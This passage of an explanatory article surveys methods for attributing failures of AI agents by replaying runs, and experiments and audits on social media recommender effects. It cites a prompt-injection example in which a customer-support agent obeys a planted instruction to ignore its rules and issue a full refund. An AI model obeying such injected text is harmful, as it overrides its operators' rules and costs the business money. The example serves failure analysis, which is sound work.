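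| | When action 1 works | When action 0 works | Success if always 1 | Success if always 0 | Effect of 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World P | Always | Only if the coin shows 0 | 100% | 50% | +1/2 |
| World Q | Only if the coin shows 1 | Always | 50% | 100% | −1/2 |

The two worlds differ only in runs where the action does not match the coin. The log contains no such runs, and collecting more logs would not help. But if these two worlds are the only possibilities, a single rerun shows which one is real. The developer restores a run in which the coin showed 1 and forces action 0, which fails in world P and succeeds in world Q.

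In a real agent, the hidden coin could be anything missing from the transcript that affects both the action and the result, such as a login session that changed what a website displayed.

Zhang sorts evidence about credit into four tiers:

- Restored-interventional evidence comes from restoring the state, changing the action and running the result.
- Observational-causal evidence comes from comparing past runs that reached the same state. Both actions must sometimes occur there, and the choice between them must be unrelated to how each would have turned out. The coin-flip log cannot meet both conditions. If the coin counts as part of the state, only one action ever occurs in each state. If it does not, both actions occur, but the choice between them follows the coin, which also affects whether an action works.
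- Model-relative counterfactuals rely on a model of the world to supply the branch that nobody ran.
- Predictive or proxy evidence is a score that forecasts the outcome or seems plausible.

Judge models, critics and likelihood ratios such as HCAPO's belong to the last two tiers unless someone has checked them against actual reruns.

### Getting the state back

Restoring an agent's earlier state is hard. Feeding the text of a log back into a language model does not recreate the model's exact internal state, and neither replaying the log nor recreating that internal state restores the files or websites the agent was using.

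Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a mistake can go unnoticed. They took snapshots at 24 points in a test environment where tools fail at random, then restored each snapshot five times. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so that only the environment could vary.

The five copies behaved identically to one another at every point, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 of them when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. Their agreement therefore did not prove that the snapshots worked. The snapshots had left out the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools would fail, so all five copies started from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position,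 every copy matched the original.

They want anyone who attributes a failure by replay to report how often restored runs match the original one, and they found no existing method that does. In their own example, the fixed program retried failed tools and the fault never changed the final result. They did not measure whether the same fault would alter a language model's behaviour. Exact replay may also be impossible with a model that a company hosts on shared machines, because its output can vary even at the most predictable setting. A developer can then only compare rates over many reruns.

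What a rerun measures also depends on what the developer changes. Suppose the assistant saved the wrong version of a form at step 3, and the developer restarts the run at step 10 with a corrected record of step 3. The form itself is still wrong, so this rerun measures only the effect of what the assistant read about its earlier work. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to restart before step 3.

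Both kinds of effect can be large. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when someone reset the code to a correct state before each task, but only 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier work. In another, researchers changed only the apparent source of a false claim. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it seemed to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared as their own thought.

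### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and give a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent has already made, though a reviewer might blame that step.

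Shah's open-source tool offers five ways to intervene at a step. It can have the agent choose again, force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the agent's history, or switch to a different model from that point on. The basic test has the agent choose again under unchanged conditions. If many reruns end well, the outcome depended on a choice the agent could easily have made differently.

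Rerunning from an early step can make that step look responsible for a later mistake. Suppose an agent takes three steps, only step 2 affects the outcome, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. In the recorded run, the agent got step 2 wrong. Rerunning from step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100 to 50 per cent. Rerunning from step 1 does the same, because the agent also chooses again at step 2, so step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2.

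Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, is to blame the latest step whose measured effect is clearly different from zero. Choosing again at step 3 changes nothing, so the blame falls on step 2. In a test model with three steps, the tool correctly identified the middle one as decisive.

However, the last chance to avoid a failure may come after the step where it began. Suppose the assistant misreads the list of documents at step 2, and a final check at step 9 catches such mistakes in 3 runs out of 10. The rule will assign blame to the check if there are enough reruns. If there are too few, the effect at step 9 may not be statistically clear, and the rule will assign blame to an earlier step.

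The basic test also compares the step with what the agent usually does, so it can miss a fault the agent usually repeats. To expose such a fault, the developer has to force the correct action at that step.

Looking at one step at a time also doesn't work when two steps cause a failure only in combination. For such cases, the tool estimates Shapley values by keeping some steps fixed and having the agent choose the others again. Shah tested it on a model that fails only if two steps both go wrong, with a third step that is irrelevant. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. Before rounding, they add up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

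That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. If the agent chooses again at both steps, the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Each step's exact share is half of that, or 0.455. The one-step test gives the earlier step an effect of 0.91, because choosing again there also reruns the later step, and gives the later step an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the 0.91 to be divided.

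Shah built the causes into these models, so the tests show that the arithmetic works, but not how reliable the tool is with a real agent, where nobody knows the true causes in advance.

### Do two sets of reruns agree?

Even when the causes are unknown, a researcher can still check whether replay gives the same answer twice. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) did this in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, using four turns from each of 43 recorded runs, or 172 turns in all. At each turn, a language model with 7 billion parameters continued the run 16 times from the original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

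The effect of an action was its success rate minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. The two sets of effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a Spearman correlation of 0.330. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both run from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if many small ones change order each time. Most effects in this audit were too small to measure well, and only 3 of the 172 were individually clearly different from zero. The order was more consistent among turns from the same run, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.600, but Zhang could calculate this for only 29 of the 43 runs. Sixteen continuations per action therefore seem enough to reveal a few large effects, but not to rank all the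 turns.

The audit also tested whether replay can rescue failed runs. For each of 30 failures, it used a score to select one of the four turns. It then used the first set of reruns to find the most successful alternative action at that turn, and the second set to measure how often that action succeeded. When the score was the model's own confidence, the new action succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original action at the same turn (interval 0.6 to 20.6). A score adapted from HCAPO gave the same result, largely because it led to the same turn in 23 of the 30 failures.

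This shows that changing the action helped. Haiyue Zhang tested whether the scores were good at choosing *where* to change it by comparing them with a random choice of turn, using the same rule to select the new action. The scores' advantage was only 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so they may be useful, useless or slightly harmful. A developer who reported only the 8.54 points could easily credit the scores with a gain that came from trying several actions and keeping the best.

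The audit also compared scores with the effects measured by replay. The median rank correlation within a run was 0.114 for a judge model, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance, and 0.019 for the HCAPO-based score, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The audit covers one small model in one simulated environment, so these figures may not apply to other agents.

### Reading the log instead

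Reruns are expensive, so many researchers instead ask a language model to read the log and name the step at fault. The main test of this is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Experts marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, but they judged this without rerunning anything. Causal Agent Replay looks for the *latest* such step, so the two can identify different steps in the same run.

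The benchmark has 126 logs from automatically designed teams and 58 logs, usually longer, from a hand-designed system. When it was released, the best method identified the exact step about 14 per cent of the time.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to produce training data for this task. Their program goes through a failed run from the beginning. At each step, a language model that knows the right answer proposes a small correction, and the program reruns the rest. It labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive error. The program also plants faults in successful runs and keeps those that then fail. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on more than 2,000 runs labelled in these two ways.

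Some of these labels could be wrong by chance because the published procedure reruns each correction only once. Suppose a rerun from any early point has a 20 per cent chance of success whether or not the correction matters. If five harmless steps come before the real error, the chance that correcting at least one of them appears to rescue the run is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Rerunning each correction several times would reduce the problem but require more computation.

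By late 2026, accuracy had risen well above the first results.

| Method | Hand-designed system | Automatically designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer, 2025 | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| EMFA, 2026 | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, 2026 | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct question | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct question | 35.7% | 52.4% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces how a mistake spread from step to step, selects up to four possible causes and asks a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. The paper calls this counterfactual verification, but the model only estimates what would have happened.

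*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on the points where one agent uses another's work. In one example, a program correctly finds that, of the US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps repeat the error. The method checks whether each agent used its sources faithfully, then asks for an overall verdict.

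The last two rows of the table come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simply gave models the log and asked them which step was at fault. The percentages are consistent with a smaller test set of 28 and 63 logs. If so, 39.3 per cent is 11 logs out of 28, and a few lucky answers could reorder the table. Even the best methods misidentify the faulty step in nearly half of the easier logs and most of the harder ones.

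Scores are sometimes much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. For each one, its builders replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then planted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the labels have better causal support than labels based on expert opinion. Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on three parts of the benchmark, and it identified the right step in 56.6 to 80.9 per cent of runs, depending on the part.

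However, a planted error may be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to its effects. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that classifies each step without using the rest of the run. In one part of the benchmark, based on a text game, it found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8 per cent. In another part, the classifier was right 95.2 per cent of the time.

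In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, which gave a second clue. Language models trained on these labels scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9.

The audit's strongest findings do not cover the three parts that BLADE used, and Guo and colleagues removed records that revealed planted errors. Even so, the audit shows that a high score on correct labels is weak evidence that a model can work out causes.

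Counting what appears in failed runs can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied how harmful instructions reached agents in a safety benchmark and found that 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks came through replies from online services. But 84.6 per cent of all the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the count is not evidence that service replies are especially dangerous.

A model that reads logs is still useful for choosing which steps to rerun. The whole BLADE analysis of 1,228 runs cost an estimated $1.90. A developer could use a similar analysis to shortlist steps, then spend the computing budget on testing them.

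### People cannot be restored

Replay requires resetting whatever the agent affected. Shah used mock tools in the demonstrations and left real tools with side effects out of scope. A mock refund tool moves no money, and a developer can erase a failed claim from a mock benefits website by resetting it.

A developer can use reruns to find out which of the assistant's steps led to the missing document, and perhaps whether the office's software would have accepted a complete file. But nobody can reset the benefits officer. An officer who receives the same file again may remember it or know about the dispute, and may have more or less time to read it. Reruns also can't show what the landlord would have done, because nobody can repeat the landlord's eight months of decisions.

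One possible substitute is to simulate the officer and the landlord with language models and rerun the eight months thousands of times. This would produce model-relative counterfactuals, the third of the four tiers. Their accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated people resemble the real ones.

The emotional-support experiments with MICA give some indirect evidence on this. The trained model improved far more on the test that shared a framework with its simulated users than on the other tests, which suggests success with simulated users can depend heavily on the assumptions used to build them. But the experiments did not compare the simulated users' reactions with those of particular real people.

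Running a simulation more often does not make it more faithful. Suppose a simulated landlord files for eviction in 60 per cent of 1,000 reruns in which the office approves the claim. The margin of error is only about 3 percentage points, but it applies only to the simulated landlord. The real landlord may have wanted the flat back and been ready to file on any pretext, or may have wanted only the rent. If both kinds of landlord would have written the same emails up to that point, a model that has only the emails has no basis for distinguishing them, which is the same problem the analyst with the coin-flip log had. Agreement among several simulated landlords would not help, just as agreement among Pakhomov and Nijkamp's five copies did not.

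A developer could test the simulation by hiding the outcomes of past cases and comparing its predictions with what happened. Predicting the overall eviction rate correctly would be only weak evidence that the simulation is fit for attribution, which requires predicting how that rate changes when the assistant acts differently. Past cases can test this only if the assistant's conduct varied for reasons unrelated to the tenants' prospects, for instance because the developer varied it at random.

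Without such a test, simulated people are better suited to rehearsing what could go wrong. A simulation might show that an officer could overlook a warning in a covering note, and the developer could then check this with real officers. But it is not a sound basis for deciding whether the assistant's mistake caused a particular tenant to lose their home.

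## What experiments and audits of recommender systems can attribute

Researchers can compare large groups of people who differ, on average, only in the software they used, even though they cannot rerun one landlord's eight months with different software. They have often done this with recommender systems such as social media feeds. These systems act on millions of people for years, and people change their behaviour in response.

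A platform's own records are a poor guide to what its recommender caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) reports that estimates based on counting clicks attribute roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity and revenue to recommendations. But when someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat, this method attributes the visit to the recommender, even if the shopper would have searched for a hat anyway.

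Researchers have four main ways to supply the missing comparison.

| Design | What researchers change | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | The behaviour or profile of an account run by a program | How the recommendations respond |
| Counterfactual bots | Whether a bot goes on copying a real person's viewing or starts following recommendations | How the recommendations differ from that person's choices |
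| Randomised feeds | Which of a platform's feeds real people use | The effect of one feed, compared with the other, on what people see, do and think |
| Re-ranking by browser extension | The order of posts in real people's feeds | The effect of seeing more or less of one kind of post |

Audits that use test accounts or counterfactual bots can only measure what the software shows, because the accounts and bots have no opinions or moods to change. Measuring how recommendations affect people requires human participants.

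### Separating viewers from the algorithm on YouTube

A test account that clicks on every top recommendation may end up watching very partisan videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) points out that this does not show that the recommender is to blame, because a real person with the same history might have chosen videos that were just as partisan, or more so.

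Their counterfactual bots make that comparison. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large US panel and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules: one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random. The researchers then calculated

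preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

The bots that relied on recommendations saw much less partisan videos than the real people who were heavy viewers of far-right channels. For people who watched mostly centrist channels, the difference was small.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts. A bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from its sidebar recommendations after another 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on its homepage after 90.

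These results are good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were pushing most viewers towards extremes in early 2023, when the bots ran. The bots could not test the algorithm as it was before YouTube changed it in 2019, because nobody outside the company can recreate that version. They also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube might make different recommendations to someone watching at a normal pace.

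The preferences this method attributes to a person may partly result from earlier recommendations, because a person's viewing history includes videos that YouTube recommended. If recommendations gave someone a taste for far-right channels in 2018, the method counts that taste as the person's own in 2022. It measures the effect of following recommendations from a certain point onwards, but not how the person acquired those tastes.

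### Switching X's feed on and off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows how much this earlier influence can matter. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Surveys before and after this period were completed by 4,965 people.

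The study amounted to two experiments. One randomly assigned 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed to either stay on it or switch the algorithm on. The other randomly assigned 3,759 participants who had been using the algorithmic feed to either stay on it or switch the algorithm off.

| Attitude after seven weeks | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
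| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

All three effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. The size of the effects of switching on is less certain than their direction. The 95 per cent interval for the first, for example, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching on moved opinion slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. This shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

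Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party.

The switching-off experiment had three times as many people as the switching-on experiment, so a small sample does not explain why it found no effect. Its estimate for the combined questions was precise enough to rule out a shift back as large as the shift from switching on.

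Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow different accounts. By the end, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

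Once a person follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that both groups would have seen at the end, and found 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on. Switching the algorithm off does not unfollow any accounts, and it had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

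This explanation has good support, but the experiment did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed were a little older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups might differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see.

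### Why removing a cause later can show nothing

A small causal model reproduces the pattern. Let *A*₁ be 1 if a person used the algorithmic feed last year, and *A*₂ be 1 if the person uses it now. *F* is 1 if the person follows activist accounts, and *Y* is 1 if the person's opinions have shifted. Suppose that

*F* = *A*₁

*Y* = *F* or *A*₂

Switching the algorithm on now changes *Y* from 0 to 1 for someone who has never used it, but switching it off now leaves *Y* at 1 for someone who has always used it, because that person still follows the accounts. An analyst who ran only the second experiment would find no effect and might conclude that the algorithm had never changed anyone's opinions, even though it is the only thing in this model that changes them. This is another case of overdetermination, because last year's feed and this year's feed are each a sufficient cause.

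Removing a cause later measures the effect of letting it continue, which can be zero even if the cause has already had a large effect. Suppose the benefits office bans AI assistants three months after refusing the tenant's claim. The tenant still loses the home five months later because the refusal stands. If evictions in the area stayed level in the months after the ban, we would learn very little from this about the harm the assistants had done. A better test would randomise which tenants get the assistant.

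Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Unlike switching off the algorithm, deactivation also removes the posts from every account a person has come to follow.

### The Meta experiment and the dispute over it

The best-known experiment on feed algorithms tested only the effect of switching them off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran it with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Participants had accepted invitations shown at the top of their feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Some kept the usual algorithmic feed, and others got a chronological one for three months.

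The change of feed greatly affected what people saw. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's CSMaP, content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6 per cent of Facebook feeds on average, rose by 68.8 per cent in the chronological feed. Uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43 per cent. People also spent much less time on both platforms. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

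Other experiments from the same election had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, among 23,377 Facebook users, reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects from removing political adverts for six weeks.

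Chance is unlikely to explain so many null results in samples this large. The results are strong evidence that these changes to existing users' feeds, which lasted weeks or months, had little effect on political attitudes. But they do not show what effect years of algorithmic feeds had already had. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents, raised a similar objection when the results came out. She argued that by autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would also fill a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

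A second dispute concerns the feed used as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. The reference action was to keep the usual algorithm, and that algorithm therefore changed during the experiment.

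Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the temporary changes caused the whole 24 per cent drop, and affected only the algorithmic feed, then the normal algorithm would have shown

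1 − (1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 22 per cent

less than the chronological feed. The algorithm would still have come out ahead, but by about half as much. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods do not match exactly, so this is only an illustration.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but this general caveat did not mention that the ranking system had changed partway through. The criticism applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy content. It could extend to the null result on attitudes only if the temporary changes also removed posts that would have affected attitudes. This is possible, but Bagchi and colleagues did not test it.

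### Changing one kind of post

Replacing a whole feed changes many things, and their effects may cancel out. In the Meta experiment, for instance, the chronological feed on Facebook contained more untrustworthy content but less incivility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one feature of the feed. *Science* published the study in 2025.

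The researchers asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign. When a participant opened the algorithmic feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. It flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them for seven days, depending on the experiment. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

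Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in US polarization. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments used separate groups and their results point in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicts.

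In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. These changes had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, thinks the study by Piccardi and colleagues directly challenges the Meta result. Both results can be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Guess and colleagues compared Meta's algorithm with a chronological feed, while Piccardi and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a version of itself that showed more or fewer hostile posts.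 Their experiment shows that a platform could reduce hostility by demoting such posts, but not how much hostility X's algorithm has caused compared with having no algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues did make that comparison and found no effect on affective polarization.

Gayo Avello also notes that the participants all used X in a web browser, not the app, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

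### Repeating an audit

Automated test accounts cost less than experiments on people, and regulators could use them to check whether a platform has fixed a problem. But the check only works if a repeated audit would produce the same result when nothing has changed. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok adapts to its users. Some of the original code was incomplete or no longer available, and TikTok's website had changed. TikTok also banned 5 of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

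Earlier audits of TikTok had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Either TikTok's algorithm had changed in the three years between the audits, or the difference came from the methods. The researchers could not tell which because they did not have the original recommendations.

Small choices about measurement also changed the results. When similarity was measured by the proportion of hashtags that videos shared, feeds for accounts in most other countries were about a tenth as similar to US feeds as US feeds were to one another. When two videos counted as similar if they had just one hashtag in common, the scores were much closer, at about 65 per cent across countries and 80 to 90 per cent within the US.

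The audit also had a hidden fault. The researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, as European privacy law allows, and found that most of the "likes" and "follows" were missing. TikTok's recommender may never have received them. An auditor who skipped this check would have reported that liking a video has little effect, when the test may not have worked. This is the same kind of mistake as trusting a snapshot of an agent's environment without comparing it with the original run.

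Another weakness of test accounts is that they usually follow rigid scripts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts on X for just over three weeks from election day in November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personas, reading every post and deciding whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

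The researchers gave accounts with the same persona the same instructions, but varied the age, location or name that X could see. If average recommendations differed between accounts with different profiles, X's response to the profile was the cause, because the accounts chose their actions by the same rule.

Across all personas, these changes had no clear average effect. Two of 18 estimates were individually significant, but neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. Within personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they pointed in different directions. Each group had only 20 accounts, so no single estimate is reliable, but joint tests support the conclusion that the same profile change affects different kinds of users differently, which averages alone would not have shown.

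The agents' algorithmic feeds also contained 23 per cent more right-leaning posts than their chronological feeds, and 39 per cent more toxic ones. Gauthier and colleagues had found a similar tilt towards conservative posts in real people's feeds the year before. Agreement between different methods makes that finding more credible, but it concerns only what X showed, not how the posts affected anyone. The agents' accounts were all new, and X may treat established users differently.

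### When the comparison group is affected too

The experiments on people assume that one person's feed does not affect anyone in the comparison group, which is doubtful on a social network. If an algorithm shows angry posts to more people, users may learn to write angrier posts, which people with chronological feeds also see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the experiment by Guess and colleagues could not capture such effects.

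Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an algorithm has raised everyone's hostility by 10 points by making posts across a platform angrier. Using the algorithmic feed adds another 2 points. An experiment that gives some users a chronological feed will find an effect of 2, although the algorithm's total effect is 12. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 2 more precise. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to vary the algorithm for entire communities that have little contact with one another.

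The tenant's assistant could have spillovers too. If thousands of tenants use it and many of their claims are incomplete, officers may fall behind, and people who filed without it may wait longer. A comparison of tenants with and without the assistant would not reveal this delay, because it affects both groups.

The experiments are also limited by their length. The two on X lasted ten days and seven weeks, and the one on Meta's platforms lasted three months. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that nobody knows whether the shift in opinion on X grows or fades over a longer period. Longer experiments would help, but participants drop out, and the platform may change its algorithm partway through.

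Platforms also control most of the evidence. FunnelAudit could run every combination of controls because its researchers had built the system, but outsiders cannot do that with X or Facebook. Working with a platform gives researchers large samples and accurate records of who saw what, but they depend on the company to tell them about changes like the 63 on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so they relied mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used, and they could also have missed a change to the algorithm.

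Researchers' access to platform data has become worse in some respects. Bagchi and colleagues report that since 2022 Facebook has not updated the data they used. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to study systemic risks on large platforms, and Mosnar and colleagues relied on it to justify running test accounts in breach of TikTok's terms of service.

### The dispute about teenagers

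Gauthier and colleagues also measured wellbeing and found no effect from switching the feed either way. But their participants were about 50 years old on average, so the result is little help in judging whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, which is perhaps the most disputed question about it.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Other researchers consider the evidence much weaker. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing in three large surveys. A few years later, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across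 the population, but accepted that social media can harm some young people and benefit others.

Part of the disagreement is about how to read surveys. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online because they are unhappy, which would make social media look worse than it is, but a small average effect could hide serious harm to a few of them. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that measures of all screen time, including television, dilute a stronger link between social media and depression in girls.

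Experiments in which people give up social media for a few weeks avoid the first problem, but their results have been mixed and many of the participants were adults. They also have the same two weaknesses as the feed experiments. A few weeks without social media may not undo the effects of years of use, and the experiments measure only the effect of quitting alone. A teenager who quits while every friend stays may feel left out, whereas students at a school that quit together might find other ways to meet.

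Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided both weaknesses by comparing US colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. Because whole campuses gained access at once, the comparison includes the effects students had on one another. It also measures the effect of introducing Facebook rather than removing it. But most of the students were adults, and the Facebook of 2004 had little in common with a modern video feed.

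This evidence makes it plausible that social media harms some teenagers, but how much it contributed to the overall rise in depression is very uncertain. The contribution of recommendation algorithms is even harder to isolate, because most of these studies measure screen time or access to a whole platform, and so cannot separate the effects of the feed from those of messages, photographs and lost sleep.

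## From an average effect to one person's harm

Even a flawless experiment on social media feeds would measure only the average difference between two groups. The same average can come from very different effects on individuals, so the experiment would not settle whether a feed harmed one particular teenager.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) distinguishes two problems. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know its likely effects, while someone who fell ill after taking it wants to know what caused the illness. The paper's example is a lawsuit that more than 3,000 women brought against Pfizer in 2014, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. The women had to prove both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it did so in the individual cases (specific causation). The court would consider general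 causation only for the highest dose, 80 mg. It found no proof of specific causation in the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

In each test case, a woman had taken Lipitor and developed diabetes, and only the link between the two was in doubt. Whether the drug caused her diabetes also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Dawid and Musio point out that a court could compare 80 mg with no drug or with 40 mg, and three years of treatment with two. For an AI system, the alternative might be not using it, using it less or using a safer version.

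### Bounds on the probability of causation

The probability of causation is the chance that a person who was exposed and harmed would have escaped the harm without the exposure:

PC = Pr(no harm without exposure | exposure and harm)

In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 10,000 adults to use an AI companion app, a chatbot designed for friendship, and another 10,000 to go without it. Within a year, 300 of the users and 200 of the others develop depression, so the risk is 3 per cent with the app and 2 per cent without it. One of the 300 sues the developer. Assume that the claimant resembles the people in the study and that chance did not distort the results.

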